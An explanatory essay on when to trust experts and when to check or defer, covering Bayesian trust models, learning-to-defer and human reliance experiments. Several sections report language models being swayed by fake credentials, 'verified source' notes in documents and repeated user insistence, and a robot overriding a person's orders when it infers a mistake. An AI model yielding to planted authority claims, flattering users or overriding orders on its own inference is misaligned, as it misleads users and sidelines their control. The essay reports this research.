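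If a stranger asks and nobody will ever find out whether she was right, being right may be worth only a few dollars to her, as a matter of pride, so she should take the shortcut. If she has to sign a report that the homeowner could sue her over, being right may be worth hundreds of dollars to her, so she should be careful. A flat fee doesn't raise her stakes, because she earns it whether she is right or wrong. A fee for each answer even gives her a reason to hurry.

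An agent should therefore not assume that an important question gets a careful answer. But it can influence how careful she is. If she values the homeowner's money at 0.03 cents on the dollar, his $40,000 is worth $12 to her, which is just enough to justify the careful method. She can consider the $40,000 only if she knows about it, so the agent should tell her what is at stake. It should also not demand an answer within 30 seconds, because that would rule out the careful method. These are predictions of the model, and the exact figures depend on the assumed accuracies and times.

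The time she takes to answer is further evidence of care, although experts sometimes answer quickly because they already know the answer.

### Evidence about competence and honesty

Philosophers have asked how to recognise an expert since Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. In the 1980s, John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a layperson can still have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. He lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts who disagree:

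- the arguments each one gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople often can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they can't check the facts or tell how strongly the facts support the conclusion. When comparing two experts, they can sometimes notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is more wary of relying on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

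Interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs, so the gap isn't an exact measure of dishonesty. Interests can also distort a sincere person's judgement. A surveyor who sells repairs may come to believe sincerely that harmless cracks are dangerous, and testing her sincerity would not reveal the bias.

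Goldman notes that laypeople may need to ask which expert has better applied her expertise to a given question. Of his five kinds of evidence, only arguments bear directly on how carefully an expert thought about that question, while credentials and track records mostly concern her ability.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, turned judgements of competence and honesty into a mathematical model and compared it with how young children learn from other people. A child hears an informant give a label *ℓ*, such as the name of an object, and infers three things at once: the true label *s*, whether the informant is knowledgeable (*k*) and whether she is trying to help (*h*). By Bayes' rule,

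$$P(s, k, h \mid \ell) \propto P(\ell \mid s, k, h)\, P(s)\, P(k)\, P(h)$$

In the model, a knowledgeable informant always believes the truth, while an ignorant one believes something at random. A helpful informant chooses the label most likely to make the child share the informant's belief, and an unhelpful one chooses a label unlikely to do so.

A simplified version with two cups, one hiding a sweet, shows how the two doubts interact. Suppose the informant has a 60% chance of being knowledgeable and a 60% chance of being helpful, and she points to the wrong cup. A knowledgeable deceiver would always do this, and an ignorant informant would do it half the time. The odds that she is a knowledgeable deceiver rather than ignorant are therefore 0.6 × 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.5, a probability of 55%. If she points to the wrong cup five times in a row, the probability rises to 95%. The child should then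 choose the cup she doesn't point to, because a liar who knows the answer is as informative as an honest person once the listener knows she is lying.

Four-year-olds can reason like this. In an experiment by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber, a puppet looked under both cups and pointed to one. Children initially followed the puppet every time. After hearing that it always told lies, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet. Shafto and colleagues could reproduce this by assuming that younger children more strongly expect people to be helpful, but they acknowledge that three-year-olds may not understand the word "liar".

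Across four experiments with four-year-olds, the model's predictions correlated 0.82 with children's choices. Versions that included only knowledge or only helpfulness could not explain all the results. But the model assumes that knowledgeable informants are always right, so it cannot represent a competent, honest person who thinks too quickly. An agent that used it to judge the surveyor would treat a hurried mistake as a sign of ignorance or deceit.

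### Track records and new cases

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise, because people can often check an answer that they could not have worked out. Few people today can predict whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A driver who can't repair a car can also tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. One success can be impressive if there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine. For yes/no questions, the agent needs a longer record.

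Suppose the surveyor was right about 18 of the last 20 walls. If every level of reliability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

$$\frac{18 + 1}{20 + 2} \approx 0.86$$

and there is a 95% chance that her true reliability lies between 70% and 97%. This nearly settles whether she is competent, since someone who guessed would get exactly 18 right only about once in 5,500 attempts. But it hardly shows how she works. An expert who was always careful would get 18 right 19% of the time, and one who always took the shortcut would do so 14% of the time. If these two habits seemed equally likely beforehand, the record raises the probability that she was careful only to 58%.

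The estimate of 86% can therefore be wrong for the next wall even if it is right on average. If she took her time on the first 20 walls and is busy now, her reliability may have fallen to 80%. Differences in difficulty can matter even more, for example if 16 of the walls were routine and four were hard.

| Type of wall | Right answers | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 16 of 16 | 94% |
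| Hard | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| All | 18 of 20 | 86% |

If the next wall is hard, her answer may be no better than a guess. An agent could keep separate records for routine and hard cases, and for hurried and unhurried ones, but each record would be short. With two right answers out of four, the 95% range for her reliability on hard walls runs from 15% to 85%. A model of the expert could help by predicting how her reliability will change under conditions in which the agent has rarely or never seen her work.

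Often no track record is available. A juror can't look up how often two rival witnesses have been right. Goldman suggests that people with proven records can give us reason to trust those they have trained or recommended, which gives credentials their value. The surveyor's certificate is good evidence if the people who awarded it were competent and set demanding standards. But it shows what she could do when she qualified, and an agent that sees only a typed claim doesn't know whether she has a certificate.

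### When professional intuition deserves trust

Experts often can't explain their judgements, so an agent may have to decide whether to trust an intuition. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. When the two compared their views, they agreed that a person can develop skilled intuition only if the environment contains reliable cues to what is happening or will happen, and the person gets enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

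Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using signs they could not at first describe. Long experience doesn't help stock pickers in the same way, because they don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it.

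Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his track record would have looked excellent.

Expertise can also be much narrower than a job title suggests. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An agent should therefore ask whether the surveyor has had good feedback on this kind of crack, rather than on buildings in general.

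Her confidence is a poor substitute for this information. People feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is sparse or poor. Klein's experts seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because being wrong put them at direct personal risk. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their field. This fits the idea that an expert's own stakes affect how well she judges, but Kahneman and Klein are describing professions, and those professions also have standard methods and clear feedback.

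When cues are weak, the agent may do better with a formula than with an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. Lewis Goldberg used 29 clinicians' judgements of 861 patients to build a formula that imitated each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same rule every time. An agent with enough of the surveyor's past judgements might learn her rule and apply it more consistently than she does. This would remove her random errors but keep her biases, and it would fail if the new wall had a feature the formula left out.

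### Learning from an expert's results

An agent that can gather its own evidence has to decide when to learn from an expert instead. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study this decision with simulated slot machines. The learner has a list of possible worlds, each with its own payoffs for the machines, and uses Thompson sampling to choose which machine to play. An expert who knows the true world plays alongside, and the learner sees how much the expert wins but not which machine the expert uses.

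In each round, the learner can update its beliefs from its own result or the expert's, but not both. It picks the source it expects to reveal more about which machine is best, using the measure of information used in rational inattention.

For example, suppose there are two machines, and the learner knows only that one pays 10 points and the other pays 3. The learner can't tell which machine is better from seeing the expert win 10 points, because the expert would win 10 whichever machine was better. Now suppose machine A would pay 10 if it were the better one, but machine B would pay only 8 if it were. If the expert wins 8 points, the better machine must be B. An expert's success is therefore informative only if the result would have been different had another option been best.

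The simulations used 500 possible worlds with 50 machines each. When the best machine paid out the same way in every world, a learner that used only the expert's results learned nothing, while the learner that compared the two sources correctly relied on its own results. When payoffs differed between worlds, comparing the two sources reduced losses by about 10% relative to using either one alone. When the true world's best machine had a distinctive payoff, comparing them reduced losses by 99% after 500 rounds, relative to a learner without an expert.

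All of this assumes a perfect expert. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested an expert who chose the best of 20 machines half the time and a random machine the other half. They compared three learners. One ignored the expert, one assumed the expert was perfect, and one estimated how often the expert chose each machine. When the expert's results carried no useful information, all three did about equally well. When the best machine had a distinctive payoff, the learner that assumed the expert was perfect kept losing heavily.

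One mistake could do so much harm because, under this design, the best machine in the true world always paid exactly 2 points. A learner that believes the expert never errs must conclude from any other payoff that it isn't in that world, so a single slip by the expert can make it permanently rule out the truth. In worlds with less distinctive payoffs, occasional random mistakes only slow a trusting learner down, but a deceptive expert who misleads it often enough can make it confidently wrong.

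The learner that modelled the expert avoided the heavy losses from a bad adviser by learning to rely on its own results, but it didn't learn to tell the expert's good choices from the random ones. The simulated expert's mistakes also didn't depend on stakes or time pressure. A surveyor may be right 95% of the time when she is careful and 80% when she is hurried, so a learner that estimates a single error rate will trust her too little when she is careful and too much when she is hurried.

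### Several advisers of unequal competence

Asking more people helps only if their answers are at least partly independent. Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Let *X* mean that the first adviser believes a claim *H*, and *Y* that the second adviser does too. The odds that *H* is true are then

$$\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

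where ¬*H* means that the claim is false. If the prior odds are even and two independent surveyors are each right 80% of the time, their agreement makes the claim 94% likely. If the second always copies the first, the last fraction equals 1 and the claim stays at 80%. The same is true if she copies only 40% of the time, as long as she is equally likely to copy true and false beliefs. A thousand followers of one guru therefore count as one opinion.

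Advisers who use the same shortcut will tend to make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other, as when two surveyors apply the same rule of thumb to the same photograph. Their agreement is better evidence if they had time to look carefully or used different methods.

When independent advisers disagree, an agent should give more weight to the more reliable ones. Suppose a surveyor who is right 90% of the time says a wall is dangerous, and three builders who are each right 65% of the time say it is safe. The surveyor's answer multiplies the odds of danger by 9, and the builders' answers together divide them by about 6.4. If the odds were even beforehand, the chance of danger is now about 58%, so the agent should believe the surveyor. If she was hurried and is only 80% reliable, the agent should believe the builders.

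Developers face this problem when they train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers. In 2022, Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman called it the expertise problem. They pointed out that how far to rely on a rating depends on who gave it and how much that person knows about that part of the task, but that the leading training methods of the time treated all ratings as if they came from the same source.

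The problem is harder when the AI system knows more than any of its raters. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks how to reduce systematic human error in that case. One proposal is to give less weight to ratings that people are unsure of, and to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Weighting by confidence alone would not be enough because, as Kahneman and Klein found, people can be confident without being skilled. Other proposals include pooling ratings, letting raters discuss them first and giving raters more time. Spending longer on one rating leaves less time for others, and the agenda notes that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions. Extra time is therefore most useful for questions of medium difficulty.

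These are open research questions, and some of the remedies conflict. For example, discussion can correct mistakes but makes people's answers less independent. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI. Several of the same researchers warn in a 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, that anchoring and satisficing distort the ratings used to train AI systems. Averaging many ratings won't remove these errors if most raters err in the same direction.

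### How language models respond to claimed credentials

Language models already adjust their answers according to who seems to endorse them. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added a line giving the answer that a person with a particular title favored. The medical titles ranged from first-year medical student to board-certified physician.

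Models generally followed people with higher titles more often, whether those people were right or wrong. The clearest case was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 54% of one set of medical questions right without help. Its accuracy rose to 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. When a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy was only about 2 percentage points lower than without help. The model also became more confident when a physician misled it.

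The fall to 19% doesn't show that the model trusted physicians too much. Right endorsements raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 36, so trusting physicians helps on average if they are right more than about 48% of the time. Real physicians would probably do better than that on medical exam questions. The greater danger is that anyone can claim to be a physician, and the model had no way to check. The models tested were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

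*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared two kinds of claim in eight models, including larger commercial systems such as GPT-5.4. Either a note attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source", or the user claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right. Most models changed their answers less often for the self-declared expert. OLMo-2 reacted about equally to both claims, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

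Being warier of the user makes some sense, because people can easily exaggerate their own expertise. But the "verified source" note was also just text, with no evidence that anyone had verified anything. An agent that searches the web or reads documents will encounter many such claims.

Kumar and Chopra also changed the models' internal activity to find out whether the two kinds of deference work the same way. For each kind of claim, they found an associated pattern of activity and removed it. In three models, removing the "source" pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the "user" pattern reduced it by at most 11. Training a model to defer less to its users may therefore leave it just as vulnerable to misleading documents.

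In one model, Qwen3.5, removing a related pattern cut agreement with wrong sources on trivia questions from 43% to 5%. The experiment didn't test whether the model could still learn from sources that were right. An agent that ignored all sources would pass a test that contained only wrong ones, so a fair test needs to include both right and wrong sources.

Results are mixed on how much models defer to users who state their own expertise, and the exact wording seems to matter a great deal. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) discusses an experiment in which users' stated expertise changed how often models agreed with them by no more than 4.4%. It argues that the experiment used vague skill levels such as "Intermediate" instead of recognised titles, and that models may discount what people say about themselves. But Kumar and Chopra cite a study in which first-person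 claims had more effect than third-person claims.

Users can also sway models by sounding certain or repeating themselves. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which models agreed more when users' language was more certain, even though certainty is weak evidence that a person is right. In a 2025 test by Jiseung Hong and colleagues, a user keeps asserting something false over several turns. When Kumar and Chopra ran it on five models, the models gave in during 25% to 58% of the conversations in which they had first disagreed, although repeating a claim adds no evidence for it.

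A model should change its answer more readily when it is uncertain than when it has good reason to be confident. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures how often models switch relative to how uncertain they were. It compares three kinds of suggestion: a neutral one, one presented as the user's own opinion, and one attributed to an attending physician or senior economist.

These experiments vary a person's title, certainty or role, but not how carefully the person thought. A researcher could keep the title the same and tell the model that the physician either glanced at the case or studied it for an hour. A model that judges reliability well should trust the physician's answer more after the hour of study.

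### What a full test would require

None of these studies tests the full process of building a resource-rational model of an expert and using it to decide whether to trust her. Jarne Ornia and colleagues come closest, since their learner models an imperfect expert and chooses what to learn from, but their expert errs at random instead of choosing how much to think. A full test would use an expert's stakes and available time to predict which method she will use, then use that prediction to estimate how reliable each answer is. It would also check whether an agent that uses these estimates makes better decisions than one that uses only her track record.

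Predicting when the surveyor is careful might improve the agent's accuracy only slightly. Suppose the agent knows she is an honest expert who is careful half the time and right 87.5% of the time on average. The agent's own image analysis is right 85% of the time, whichever method she uses, so without predictions it should always believe her. If it could tell exactly when she had been careful, it could believe her then and otherwise rely on its own analysis, and it would be right 90% of the time. If its predictions of her care were right only 70% of the time, it would be right 87.75% of the time, just 0.25 percentage points better than always believing her. If its own analysis were right only 75% of the time, even perfect predictions wouldn't help, because she would be more accurate than the agent even when she hurried, and it should believe her either way.

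A model of the expert is therefore useful only if it predicts quite accurately how much care she takes on individual questions. So far, resource-rational models have been better at predicting averages than individual cases, as the studies of online chess showed. An agent may get better predictions by asking the surveyor how long she looked at the photograph and what she checked, provided she answers honestly.

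## When should a decision be handed over, and when is advice worth checking first?

Advice is worth checking when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss from acting on a wrong answer, outweighs the time and effort of checking. The same rule applies whether a person relies on a machine or a machine relies on a person. As the rule predicts, people in experiments accept fewer wrong answers from a machine when checking is easier and when they have more to gain. But they revise their trust too slowly, and a machine's mistakes on one task affect how much they rely on it for another.

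### A rule for checking

Suppose the surveyor from the previous section looks at a photograph of a cracked garden wall. If the homeowner's agent acts on a wrong answer, the mistake costs $1,000, either for a needless repair or for the damage when the wall falls. For $200, the agent can send an engineer who always finds the truth.

Let *r* be the surveyor's reliability, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *k* the cost of the check. Acting on her answer unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*L*. The check removes that loss and costs *k*, so the agent should check when

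$$(1-r)\,L > k$$

*L* is 10 and *k* is 2, both in hundreds of dollars. Given the agent's doubts about her expertise, her reliability is 0.71 if she took the shortcut and 0.815 if she was careful.

| How she reached her answer | Reliability | Expected loss without a check | Cost of the check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.71 | 2.9 | 2 | check |
| Careful method | 0.815 | 1.85 | 2 | act on her answer |
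| Unknown, each equally likely | 0.7625 | 2.375 | 2 | check |

The agent should check whenever her reliability is below 1 − *k*/*L*, which is 80% here. If it can't tell how carefully she worked, it should check every time, at $200 per wall. If it could tell, it would pay $200 each to check half the walls and accept an expected loss of $185 on each of the others, an average of $192.50 per wall. Knowing how careful she was is worth only $7.50 per wall.

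The two kinds of mistake often have very different costs. If the crack is in the house itself, a needless repair still wastes $1,000, but a collapse loses $40,000. Suppose the agent knows that the surveyor is an honest expert who took care, so she is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that, before she answered, the crack seemed as likely to be dangerous as safe. If she says "dangerous", the expected loss from acting on her answer is 5% of $1,000, or $50, so the agent should order the repair. If she says "safe", the expected loss is 5% of $40,000, or $2,000, so the agent should send the engineer.

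Checking an answer also gives evidence of how reliable the adviser is, which can justify checks that wouldn't be worth making for a single question. Suppose a wrong answer loses $1,000, a check costs $250, and a new adviser is equally likely to be one who is right 95% of the time or one who is right 60% of the time. An unchecked answer has an expected loss of $225, so an agent with only one question should not check. An agent that knew which kind of adviser it had would trust the good one, with an expected loss of $50 per question, and check the bad one every time for $250. That averages $150 per question, $75 less than never checking. An agent with dozens of questions should therefore check the first few answers.

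### Imperfect checks and second thoughts

Real checks miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Let *d* be the chance that a check flags a wrong answer and *f* the chance that it flags a right one. If there are only two possible answers and the agent reverses any answer the check flags, the check's value is

$$\big[\,d\,(1-r) - f\,r\,\big]\,L - k$$

The first term in the brackets is the chance of correcting a mistake, and the second is the chance of spoiling a right answer.

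Suppose the surveyor took the shortcut and the agent can get a second opinion for $200 instead of sending the engineer. If the second surveyor is right 95% of the time and her errors are independent of the first surveyor's, her opinion saves $240 on average and is worth buying. If she is right 90% of the time, it saves only $190, which is less than its price. If she is right 70% of the time, she is less reliable than the first surveyor, so the agent should keep the original answer even when they disagree, and her opinion by itself is worth nothing.

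If the second surveyor relies on the same rule of thumb and catches only half of the first surveyor's mistakes, her opinion saves at most $145, even if she never raises a false alarm.

The agent could instead ask the original surveyor to think longer. Switching from the shortcut to the careful method raises her reliability by 10.5 percentage points, which is worth $105 to the homeowner. It takes her another 35 seconds, which costs $1.75 at her rate of 5 cents a second. The expected loss is then $185, and the agent no longer needs the engineer. The total is about $187, compared with $200 for sending the engineer straight away.

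This works only if she takes more care. In the previous section, she needed about $11.67 at stake to choose the careful method for her own benefit. A $12 bonus for a right answer would be enough, provided the right answer eventually becomes known, and the total would still be below $200. But more thought doesn't help someone who is guessing. If the agent were only 30% sure that she was an expert, even a careful answer would be right only 63.5% of the time. The agent would have to send the engineer anyway, so it should not pay her to think longer.

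### Handing over the decision

An agent that can judge the wall itself must decide whether to consult the surveyor. If its own analysis is right with probability *m*, and consulting her costs *c*, it should hand over the decision when the expected saving, (*r* − *m*)*L*, is greater than *c*. Suppose the agent is right 85% of the time, a consultation costs $60, and a mistake still loses $1,000. Handing the decision to a careful surveyor who is right 95% of the time saves $100 on average, which is more than her fee. Handing it to a hurried surveyor who is right 80% of the time makes a mistake more likely, so the agent should not do it even if she charges nothing.

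Machine learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a classifier that answers questions and a rejector that decides which ones to pass to an expert. The system learns from the expert's past decisions. Training the classifier and rejector together lets the classifier concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong.

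The natural aim is to minimise the number of wrong final decisions, but this count is hard to optimise because a small change to the system usually leaves it the same. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smooth penalty that generalises cross-entropy, a standard measure of how much probability a model assigns to the right answer. They proved that the penalty is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule given enough data and a flexible enough system.

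In later work, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers systems that choose among several experts, with more realistic costs that can vary from case to case. The experts can be other AI models, so a small language model could pass questions it is unsure about to a larger one. In 2026, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studied experts who vary while the system is still learning, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* studied advice that depends on the expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers language models and congested experts, who have more cases than they can handle promptly. Congestion makes each handover less worthwhile, because every new case delays the others.

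If a system learns only from decisions the surveyor made when she had plenty of time, it will hand her too many cases when she is busy, unless it can predict when she will switch to the shortcut.

### Disobeying a fallible person

A machine that takes orders faces a similar choice, because the person may have ordered the wrong thing. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that doesn't know what a person wants and has to infer it from her orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. She makes random mistakes that follow the Boltzmann model, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The robot's advantage over simple obedience is

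$$\Delta = E\big[\,R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\,\big]$$

where *R* is how good the action is for her. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

For example, suppose a woman usually orders a ticket for the cheapest direct train. One morning she orders one for a train that costs more and arrives later. An assistant that has learned her habits can infer that she probably clicked on the wrong line and book her usual train instead.

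Milli and colleagues proved that if each decision is independent of the next, a robot that makes the best use of a person's past orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys her. It does strictly better unless she never makes mistakes. As the robot learns what she wants, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones. If she makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more by departing from her orders, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less informative.

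All this assumes that the assistant's model includes everything she cares about. Suppose it includes only price, arrival time and number of changes, and she ordered the later train because a friend will be on it. The assistant will treat a good order as a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models left out some of the person's concerns disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant concerns obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many concerns.

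They also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it works out which preferences would make that order most likely, then tests whether the order is the best action given those preferences. If the model is complete, nearly all orders should pass. If many fail, the person probably cares about something the model leaves out, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with incomplete models without harming the others.

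The test still assumes that mistakes are random. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people don't really err at random and call for better models.

Their robot also can't ask what she meant. Suppose the wrong ticket would cost her $20, and answering a question takes ten seconds of her time, worth 10 cents. By the rule for checking, the assistant should ask before overriding her unless it is more than 99.5% sure that she made a mistake.

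### Giving advice only when it will help

In medicine and other high-stakes work, a person often has to make the final decision, so the machine can only advise. Advice changes the outcome only if it contradicts the person's first judgement, and she then has to spend time working out whether the advice is right. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, note that experts who face too many contradictions may start to ignore the system altogether.

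We can work out when a machine should speak up from the same quantities as before. Suppose it disagrees with a doctor on a yes/no question, and is right in such disagreements with probability *m*. She accepts its advice with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> when it is right and *p*<sub>0</sub> when it is wrong. If *c* is the value of the time she spends reconsidering, the value of giving the advice is

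$$\big[\,m\,p_1 - (1-m)\,p_0\,\big]\,L - c$$

Suppose a machine can advise a person when it disagrees with her decision. A mistake loses $1,000, the time she spends considering the advice costs $100, and the machine is right in 80% of disagreements. If she accepts half of its advice, regardless of whether it is good, giving advice gains $200 on average. If she accepts only a tenth, giving advice loses $40 on average, so the machine should not advise her even though it is probably right. Her ability to tell good advice from bad matters too. If she accepts 60% of good advice and 30% of bad, giving advice gains $50 on average even when the machine is right in only half of the disagreements.

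The 2022 paper describes TeamRules, a program that learns when to advise a particular person. It needs a record of her decisions, how confident she was in each, and whether she accepted advice that contradicted her. A model uses this record to predict how likely she is to accept the next piece of advice. People are less likely to change their minds when they are confident, whether or not they are right. TeamRules then searches for a set of simple if-then rules. In training, it penalises wrong advice in proportion to the chance that she will accept it, and adds a fixed penalty each time its advice contradicts her.

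TeamRules gives advice only if the person is at least 50% likely to accept it. This cut-off is hard to justify when a lot is at stake. If a mistake costs $10,000 and the doctor accepts 40% of all advice, the warning in the example is worth $2,300, but TeamRules would withhold it.

The same three researchers developed a more general approach in *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), in which the system withholds advice predicted to do more harm than good. They point out that having two radiologists read each image improves accuracy, but that US hospitals have not widely adopted it because it doubles the cost of diagnosis. They also argue that a less accurate model can help a doctor more than a more accurate one if it does well on the cases she finds hard.

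Selective advice beat the alternatives in both papers, but the advice-takers were simulated. If the system normally warns a real doctor of mistakes, she may take its silence as approval, even when it reached a different conclusion and predicted that she would reject its advice.

The approach also depends on predicting whether people will accept advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, studied this with more than 1,100 online participants. People answered questions, saw advice and could then revise their answers. Everyone in a task got advice from the same source, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from people. They measured its influence as

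$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Someone who moves from 40 to 60 after advice of 80 has a weight of 0.5.

People seemed to decide first whether to use the advice, and then how much to change their answer. Labelling the advice as an AI's or a human's mainly affected the first decision and made little difference to the second. Participants were more likely to use "AI" advice when dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes, tasks at which most thought an AI would do better than the average person. They were more likely to use "human" advice when detecting sarcasm, which 80% expected people to do better. When dating paintings, participants improved by 11.8 percentage points with advice labelled as an AI's and 7.1 points with advice labelled as human.

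### Accepting an answer as a shortcut

Someone who accepts a machine's answer unchecked takes a shortcut. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a wrong answer and underreliance when they reject a right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. People may have to rely on a system they don't trust.

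A high rate of overreliance doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time, a mistake costs $10 and a check costs $1. The best policy is to accept every answer unchecked, because that loses only 50 cents per answer on average. A researcher who looked only at the wrong answers would find that people following this policy accepted all of them, and would report 100% overreliance.

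In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Earlier studies had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because checking the explanations had taken about as much effort as solving the original problems.

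In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, with no route shown | More |
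| Route highlighted, easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Route highlighted, hard maze | Less |
| Route written out as "left, up, right" instead of highlighted | More |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Less |

The results mostly follow the rule. An easy maze takes little effort to solve, so a highlighted route saves hardly any. In a hard maze, which is 50 squares by 50, following a highlighted route is much quicker than searching the maze. Written directions took so long to follow that they did no better than the answer alone. In a small exploratory test, the highlighted route turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

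Under the rule, a larger bonus justifies more checking. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check raises the expected bonus by 0.2 cents when a correct maze earns 1 cent, and by 10 cents when it earns 50. The studies' usual pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. At that rate, the small bonus justifies 0.6 seconds of checking and the large one 30 seconds.

In the last study, people could earn 100 credits for completing a maze with only the AI's answer, or accept fewer credits to also see its route. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. People therefore preferred the explanations that saved them the most effort.

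These checks were unusually good, because anyone who followed the route of a wrong answer would see it cross a wall. A language model can explain a wrong answer fluently and with no obvious flaw. In the formula for imperfect checks, *d* is then low, so people may be right not to spend time reading the explanation. This may help explain why other attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found improvements, five found harm and six found no clear effect. Only two used experts in the field or experienced AI users, so the results provide little evidence about people who can quickly check an answer from their own knowledge.

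### Trust that spreads between tasks

Someone who follows the rule needs to know how reliable the machine is on the task at hand. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether people judge that reliability separately for each task. Their 611 participants played a farmer who predicts how much water two imaginary crops need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, they got a hint that temperature doesn't matter and wind matters a lot. For the hard crop, they had to find the pattern themselves.

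Participants first saw 20 examples of the AI's predictions for each crop and made ten practice predictions with feedback. Then, in ten paid rounds, they decided separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. The AI was as accurate as possible on both crops for some participants, but made large systematic errors on one crop for others. The table shows how often participants handed over the decision for a crop on which the AI was as accurate as possible.

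| Crop handed over | Random variation in water needs | AI also accurate on the other crop | AI inaccurate on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large but rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large but rare | 71% | 82% |

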